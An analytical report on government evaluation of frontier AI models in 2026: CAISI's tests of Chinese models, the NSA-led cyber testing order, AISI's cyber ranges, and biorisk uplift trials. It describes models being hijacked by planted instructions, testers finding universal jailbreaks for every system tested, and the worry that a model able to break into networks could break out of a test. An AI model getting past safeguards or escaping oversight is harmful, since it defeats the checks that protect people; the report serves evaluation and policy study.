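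DeepSeek's own figures put its model level with American models only two months old. Much of the disagreement with CAISI comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which reduces the risk that it chose tests to make the Chinese model look bad. Outsiders still can't check the private tests.

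CAISI's critics object less to its results than to how officials interpreted them. Eric Hartford points out in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an essay on the 2025 evaluation, that CAISI had found no malicious code, backdoors or theft of data in DeepSeek's models. He is right that when a model obeys planted instructions, this is a defect but not evidence of sabotage. British officials drew the same distinction about Huawei's badly written code. Lutnick ignored it when he presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". He also used them to celebrate American dominance, which made a technical assessment look like trade promotion.

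The evaluations seem fairer than Lutnick's account of them. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, resisted every publicly available hijacking attack it tried. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability on par with that of an American model released six months earlier. CAISI would probably have left these findings out if it were only producing propaganda.

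The tests for censorship are further from catastrophic risk. CAISI asks a model about politically sensitive subjects and counts how often its answers match Chinese Communist Party talking points. Answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese but 7 per cent in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. This matters to someone building a news service on the model, but the test does not measure risks from weapons or loss of control.

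CAISI kept this task even after the White House told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out in July, as did NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with AISI of a later Moonshot model. The administration evidently objected less to publicity about Chinese models than about American ones, or made exceptions for the Chinese models.

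### The June 2026 order

In May, Trump postponed a different order hours before its planned announcement. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that it might hurt American companies competing with China. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, the draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days before their public release, with classified evaluations by the NSA. Companies would have taken part voluntarily.

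He signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Most of it concerns the defence of computer networks. The assessment of models is in section 3, and the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out this procedure:

1. **A classified benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop secret tests of the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They consult several other bodies, including NIST.
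2. **A threshold.** The NSA's director determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. **A check on each model.** A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition.
4. **Government access.** If it does, the developer can let the government use the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
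5. **Early access for trusted partners.** The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, before attackers have it.

After that, the developer can release the model to everyone. The order rules out using section 3 to create a compulsory licence or permit.

The government's 90-day window in the draft order ended at public release. The 30-day window in the final order ends at release to trusted partners, who may then have the model for weeks before the public does. The government could therefore first see a model much more than 30 days before its public release. However, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply.

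The scheme is also not quite as voluntary as it looks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the administration's other approaches, which included making Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Competitors that saw this happen have a good reason to volunteer.

The order doesn't mention CAISI. Its parent, NIST, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult it about the threshold. NIST therefore has no decision to make under the order, whereas in the Dual_EC_DRBG affair twenty years ago it could have rejected the NSA's advice and failed to do so. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce keep the testing of biological, chemical and nuclear risks. The same NSA specialists may well work on both the cyber testing and the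 TRAINS testing, since the agency belongs to the taskforce.

Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order lets one agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order is slightly ambiguous, because the sentence that gives the NSA's director the decision follows one about the threshold, not about individual models. Liu's reading is still the natural one, since the order names no one else to apply the threshold. She also objects that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a hospital or bank can't tell whether it qualifies.

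Liu's remedy for the first problem is to let federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard. These centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and they don't depend on money from AI companies. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less clearly independent of the agency whose work they were checking. CAISI belongs to a different department and already has relationships with the companies, so it might be a better choice if it had enough money and staff. Liu would have NIST write the public criteria for trusted partners.

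There is still a good case for keeping some cyber tests secret. A realistic test might use unfixed software flaws, or techniques that the NSA has seen hostile states use, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Developers might also train a model on questions they had seen, or aim for a score just below a known threshold. DeepSeek V4's poor score on PortBench shows why private questions are useful. But PortBench is not classified, and a civilian centre wrote it, so this argument supports keeping questions secret more than it supports putting a spy agency in control.

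Another argument for giving security agencies a bigger role is that they have become better at testing models. A former federal official who had seen the May draft told CyberScoop that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, but that officials now felt ready to examine a model on their own. Doing so would make the government less dependent on a developer's account of its product, though the claim that officials are ready comes from one anonymous person who had been talking to the administration.

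The Congressional Research Service also warns that if the government collects details of the most capable models and the weaknesses they expose, its systems become an attractive target for hackers. The order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for the new benchmark.

### How CAISI lost its standing

The White House removed CAISI's director, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, before Trump signed the order. The successor resigned a few months later, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. That successor appears to have been Chris Fall, who was director when CAISI announced the May agreements.

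The order came out of an argument within the administration. Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in evaluating models, and they largely won. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, according to the Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had urged officials to preserve the centre's powers and publicly called for it to have more resources. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow companies down.

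A presidential memorandum of 5 June also mentions security officials but not CAISI in its section on threats to AI. The Action Plan had given CAISI a role in data-centre security a year earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum instead directs the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on data-centre security.

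The informal reporting line to the White House that emerged in November divides opinion. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites critics who fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry, and others who think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The evidence so far favours the critics, because the centre's budget has hardly changed and White House officials had already made it withdraw one announcement and stop publishing assessments.

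CAISI gained agreements and tasks for most of its first year under its new name. Its position weakened in the spring of 2026, after models that can carry out cyber-attacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos, forced a hands-off administration to take an interest in testing. The new name alone does not explain this, because a president who had kept the word "safety" would have faced the same models and probably the same pressure from the NSA's supporters.

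Justifying CAISI's work mainly by national security may still have made the transfer easier, because officials with a stronger claim to that subject could then argue that the work belonged to them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and that this pushes privacy, consumer protection and civil rights into the background.

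### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump chose the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The reported charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which formally houses CAISSI (formerly CAISI).

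Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory powers. Its 120-day review will end in a report to Trump and his chief of staff. According to the Hindustan Times, the report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation. The group will also look at threats to the water supply, farming, transport and finance.

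Under its charter, the group will consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Such a requirement could matter a great deal to government testers, who might currently learn of an incident only if the company chooses to report it.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat in Congress, said the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and her Democratic colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would protect anyone or merely serve as public relations. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to the way financial regulators manage risk. The comparison is odd because the group has no powers, whereas the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish firms that ignore them. Trump has promised wide consultation, and Fortune's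 *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations among those to be consulted, alongside AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure.

The number of bodies involved has kept growing. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force, led by two officials who report to Attorney General Todd Blanche. Its job is to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, and it will work with Clayton, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This looks like work for prosecutors and does not add another testing agency.

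The administration has also asked the companies to check themselves. In September six of them signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls. On 3 December administration officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

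An auditor hired by a company can examine the company's internal controls more closely than CAISSI's small staff could, but the company can also limit what the auditor sees or end the contract. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testing if companies do this for themselves. The June order gives the NSA a role in testing cyber capabilities that no private auditor could fill. For other dangers, the government's role depends largely on whether Clayton's group leaves CAISSI enough staff and access to test for them.

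## Testing models for cyber-attack capability

AISI has tested models for cyber-attack capability since 2023 and publishes many of the results, so its work offers the clearest view of how a government measures a model's ability to hack. Its testers began by questioning models in a chat window, then gave them small hacking problems. They made the tests harder because the models kept improving, and they now also put models on simulated company networks and tell them to take control.

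### Single tasks

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to reach a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A program can check the answer, so testers can run many attempts without an expert marking each one. AISI grades its challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them, using four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice (under a year), practitioner, and expert (usually more than ten years).

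According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best models solved under 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about 50 per cent two years later. In 2025 a model solved an expert-level task for the first time. Scores then rose faster. By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was solving more than 85 per cent of the apprentice tasks, according to UC Today, and 73 per cent of the expert ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well a few weeks later, scoring 71.4 per cent on the hardest tasks against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. Mythos Preview's score differs between the two evaluations, so AISI may have changed the tasks or the scoring, and a gap of a few points means little.

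The scores also depend on how hard the testers try to improve a model's performance. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, and raised its score by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold could reach a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) that the old one needed. A published score is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum, because someone else may get better results from the same model.

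Single tasks show whether a model has particular skills, but a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many computers. Single tasks also no longer distinguish between the best models. UC Today notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored close to Mythos Preview on them, although Mythos Preview was clearly better at attacking a whole network.

Most cyber benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw, which is different from finding one in ordinary software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws but perhaps a smaller one in finding them. Companies recorded a far larger number of serious flaws after Anthropic gave them the model, but they were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised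 four false alarms.

### Task length as a measure of progress

AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete at a set level of reliability. To measure task length, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths to estimate the length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes.

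The 16 minutes are human working time, used as a measure of difficulty. A model may be much faster or slower. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 spent less than 11 minutes on one problem that might take an expert about 12 hours.

If the horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*).

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. If the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, it would have been less than an hour by May 2026. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest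 tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

By then, AISI's tasks were too easy to measure the horizon properly. The longest takes 12 hours, and testers can't find the task length at which a model fails a fifth of the time if it hardly ever fails. AISI had already limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which lowers scores, and without that limit it could not calculate a horizon for the newest models at all. It could therefore say that these models had exceeded the trend, but not by how much or whether a new, faster trend had begun.

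Other estimates support the general pace. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering from the results of METR, a research non-profit. AISI's own figure of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 when any one model is left out.

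According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Prime Minister Burnham drew on AISI's research, including the doubling times, when he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon build itself without human control. The doubling times are only indirect evidence for that, because they measure hacking rather than AI research.

### "The Last Ones" and the limits of ten attempts

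A cyber range is a simulated network for a model to attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents a small company's network, and an attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond to it, and it is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm.

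In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

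The newer version looks twice as reliable, but ten attempts are too few to establish this. Suppose that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, *p*. The lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 is the value of *p* at which 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

Σ (from *k* = 3 to 10) C(10, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*) = 0.025.

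Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. The solution is about 7 per cent. The upper end, about 65 per cent, is the value at which 3 or fewer successes would be equally unlikely. The table uses the same method for AISI's other results, including those from a harder range, Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the true success rate |
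|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 attempts, the split between the versions would be at least as uneven as three and six 37 per cent of the time. Failing all ten attempts is also only weak evidence that a model cannot succeed, because its true success rate could still be as high as 31 per cent.

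However, a single success shows that a model can finish the range, and an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 30 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. Even at 7 per cent, it is about one half. This assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts, which is realistic only for a badly defended network.

The two results also show why testers need to know which version of a model they have. Epoch AI treats the stronger version as the one Anthropic gave to selected companies on 7 April to help them secure their software. If that is right, AISI's first results, published six days later, were for a weaker version than those companies were already using.

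### A harder range

"The Last Ones" could not show whether a model would beat a well-protected network, so AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range with SpecterOps, an American security company. The NCSC helped review the network's security. Zero Energy had much stronger protections than "The Last Ones", and its builders did not plant a route to the goal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

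AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved Zero Energy, its hardened cyber range, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 of computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget quotes de Zoete, AISI's director, as saying "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

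A mistake in the set-up made the range easier than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the models could reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that AISI's checks had missed the error. AISI plans to correct it and to test models from starting points both outside and inside the network.

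Other conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get from them. Automated security software protected the computers, but no security team watched the network, and one important Windows protection was off. Most real organisations also rely on cloud services, which the range lacked, though many have worse security than the range did.

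GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which leaves little doubt that it is reliable on this network but doesn't show how many other networks it would beat. Results on a single range can also exaggerate progress between models. If one obstacle is much harder than the rest, a slightly better model may succeed every time where its predecessor always failed.

Private tests show a large but less abrupt improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model-evaluation company Irregular, reports that average success on a set of simulated attacks rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On challenges using real software and hardware, success rose from 14 to 63 per cent in the easy group and from 17 to 39 per cent in the hard group. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy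 ones, so human ratings of difficulty don't always match how models perform.

In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC issued a warning based on AISI's results. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

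Haigh also expected open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking skills during 2027, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that they were only a few months behind. This is plausible but less certain than the rest of his warning. AISI had said in July that its estimate of the gap did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

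### What is known of the American tests

Much less test evidence is public in the US. CAISI's published cyber results are mainly for Chinese models, with American ones for comparison. Its ability scale shows how far one model is behind another without timing human experts. But a score on that scale doesn't show whether a model could break into a bank's network, which a test on a realistic range can at least suggest.

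Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA's classified benchmark uses single tasks, simulated networks or real systems. The agency may well have harder and more realistic tests than AISI does, but the public would probably never hear of an error in them like the one in Zero Energy.

### The recast or stronger models

AISI's cyber testing improved greatly after the government renamed the institute in February 2025. A change in its written mandate can't explain the improvement, because the 2023 founding paper already required the institute to test for cyber-crime. Funding is not a good explanation either, because the government planned a slightly smaller budget for AISI after the renaming.

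AISI got useful help from the NCSC, which the government named as a partner in the recast. The NCSC reviewed Zero Energy and wrote guidance with AISI on using AI for defence, which AISI summarised in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. The recast may have brought the two closer, though AISI was already working with the national security community in 2023.

AISI's output is easier to explain by stronger models than by its change of name. AISI says it has built harder tests since 2023 to keep pace with AI. It needed a new range, Zero Energy, because models had solved its earlier ones, and it would have needed something similar under its old name. The models' improvement was also real, and not a product of how AISI chose to test them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, many of them from companies and universities, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the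 previous trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months.

AISI's results clearly shaped the NCSC's advice. Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to repair exposed systems within hours. The effect on developers is harder to see. According to Diario TI, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and OpenAI released it in mid-November, which left little time to act on the findings.

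CAISI was given a security mandate similar to AISI's and faced the same models, but in June 2026 the White House told it to stop publishing assessments, and the new order gave the main cyber decisions to the NSA. A security mandate therefore doesn't guarantee that an institute will do stronger testing. AISI most likely made progress because better models created the need for it, while the security mandate made some of the cooperation easier.

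### Whether cyber draws too much of the effort

A security mandate could still push testers towards cyber risks and away from others. Hacking ability is comparatively easy to measure because a program can check whether the model has reached its goal. A run costs a few hundred dollars and needs no laboratory or volunteers. The NCSC and the NSA also want the results for their own work, while they have less use for a study of whether people become dependent on chatbots.

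The best answer to this concern is that the threat is real. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro. Some of that rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. But ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that even in the year to August, the NCSC dealt with 80 nationally significant incidents of all kinds. Real attacks also let testers check whether the skills they measure matter outside the laboratory.

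Cyber capability has become harder to measure. A capture-the-flag challenge is easy to score, but the Zero Energy range took experts months to build, and the models beat it at the first attempt. Ranges also help with research on loss of control, because a model that can break into a network may be able to break out of a test. Besides cyber, AISI's December 2025 report covers biology, chemistry, safeguards, loss of control and people's emotional reliance on AI.

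The concern is stronger in the US, where the June 2026 order's scheme would not cover a model that was poor at hacking, even if it could greatly help someone make a biological weapon.

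## Testing models for biological and chemical weapons risk

Testers can't safely have someone build a biological weapon to see how much a model helps, so they use substitutes: exam questions, written plans, harmless laboratory work by beginners, and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Laboratory trials give the best evidence of how much a model helps, but they take months, so most published results come from the easier tests.

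Biological attacks are rare, partly because the people who want to carry them out seldom have the skills. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the risk researcher David Manheim as saying that "most people don't want to do terrorism". A model would therefore increase the risk mainly by giving skills to someone who already had the motive.

### Questions and written plans

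AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or similar professional experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. AISI found that by late 2025 the best models exceeded the experts' biology score by up to 60 per cent in relative terms, which puts the top score at about 61 per cent. The questions test only knowledge, which AISI calls "far from sufficient" on its own for matching the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

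Troubleshooting questions are closer to real work because they describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask why. On AISI's set of biology questions, human experts scored 44 per cent and the best models about 83 per cent. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions that included photographs, such as a picture of a contaminated dish.

A model's good score doesn't show how much it would help a beginner. SecureBio, an American non-profit, has a virology test of 322 troubleshooting questions. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices using models scored 28 per cent, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. The novices may have had weaker models, but they probably also asked poor questions or failed to recognise good answers.

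Novices gain a great deal from AI models on tasks they can finish at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet. Those with models were about four times as accurate across eight sets of tasks, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. The review concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

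AISI also tests planning by asking models for step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Two models grade the answers on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing. To check the grading, AISI carried out some of the plans in a laboratory, and found that models first produced workable ones in late 2024. In a separate comparison, non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology procedure as a group that used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

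An increase in odds can be larger than the increase in the share of people who succeed. If a fifth of the internet group had written workable plans, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54 per cent of the other group had done so, or 2.7 times the share. AISI does not give the success rates or group sizes alongside its result. A person with a workable plan may also fail to carry it out.

### A trial with 153 beginners

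Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest trial of its type. Active Site randomly gave 77 people access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 the internet only. The companies' safety filters were off, so they could not mask the models' abilities.

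The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They knew their goals but had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence but used only harmless materials. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Suppose the models made no difference and the same nine people would have finished in either group. The chance that at least four of the nine were in the group with models is then

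*P* = Σ (from *k* = 4 to 9) C(77, *k*) C(76, 9 − *k*) / C(153, 9) = 0.76,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The result is therefore just what one would expect if the models were useless. But it is also compatible with quite useful models, because nine finishers are too few to tell the difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

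Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6 per cent, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12 per cent. They would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

Their other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it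 is weaker evidence than the main measure, but it suggests that the models of mid-2025 were unlikely to have a very large effect on a typical task.

The benefit may have been small because the models made mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

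The trial could also have overstated the danger, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, as a real attacker would have to. But it could have understated the danger because the participants were beginners. A scientist from a neighbouring field might get much more from a model because they could spot its errors.

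Two charitable funders and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, paid for the trial. No government body funded it or employed its authors. The acknowledgements list six AI companies that helped, but neither AISI nor CAISI. They also list the advisory board's members without affiliations, so a government scientist may have advised in a personal capacity.

### AISI's laboratory studies and the newer models

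AISI has done laboratory studies of its own but has published only a brief description of them. It wrote in December 2025 that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* made the stronger claim that models were helping non-experts do laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach".

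That claim is stronger than the public evidence. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people without models succeeded at growing cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult, so a novice's success with a model doesn't show that the novice needed it. People who consult a model more may just be working harder, and Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavy use and success. They cite AISI's report among earlier laboratory studies that were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both. AISI may have better unreleased evidence, and it said it aimed to publish more.

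The bigger gap is in trials of newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes a trial that Reflection, an AI company, ran before releasing its Beam model. Novices planned, on paper, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and the trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The evidence doesn't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gave novices material help. The trial was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and comparing two models can't show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

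No randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public yet. Laboratory results from mid-2025 are poor evidence about these models, because models improved so much at hacking in 2026. Developers expect biology to be the next field they will have to secure after cybersecurity, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

There is even less evidence on chemical weapons. AISI's published chemistry results come mainly from questions it puts to models, and the public trials with beginners cover biology. Yet the cult Aum Shinrikyo used a chemical weapon in a terrorist attack in 1995, killing 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo underground.

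### Getting past the safeguards

A model that could help a novice is less dangerous if the novice can't get it to answer. AISI's testers therefore pose as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer many types of harmful request. By December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested.

Getting past the safeguards had become slower, at least for biology. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system, while AISI's testers needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method for the later one. AISI credits extra layers of protection, such as programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and faster repair of known weaknesses.

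This comparison covers two unnamed systems, so it doesn't show that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger. Simple, widely known tricks still worked on some recent systems, and most systems were easier to defeat on subjects other than biology. Anyone can cheaply remove the trained refusals from an open-weight model. The seven hours is the time it took to discover a jailbreak, and others may be able to use it in minutes once someone shares it.

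Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models do. AISI found that models' scores on a science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attack. The effort a company puts into its defences seems to matter more. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies, said one company added safeguards after he flagged alarming answers, but that he thought them insufficient.

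Safeguard tests measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, but a compliant answer may be wrong or useless to a beginner. Testers need to know both how much a model could help and how easily someone could get that help.

### Checking results without helping an attacker

A full report of a biological evaluation might tell an attacker which model to use and which steps it can help with, so AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret. Outsiders therefore can't check its findings, including reassuring ones. SFist reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to concerns from Relman and others by saying that the chatbots' answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. Nobody can judge that claim without seeing the answers, which the experts have good reason to withhold.

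The H5N1 dispute was harder to resolve because the dangerous details were themselves the scientific result. An evaluation can often avoid this problem by using a harmless substitute, although a harmless virus is an imperfect guide to a dangerous one. Hong and colleagues chose tasks that did not combine into anything dangerous, registered their main measure before the trial began and released their analysis code. A board with experts in virology, biosecurity and national security assessed the risks and approved publication. One drawback is that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, had a seat on that board.

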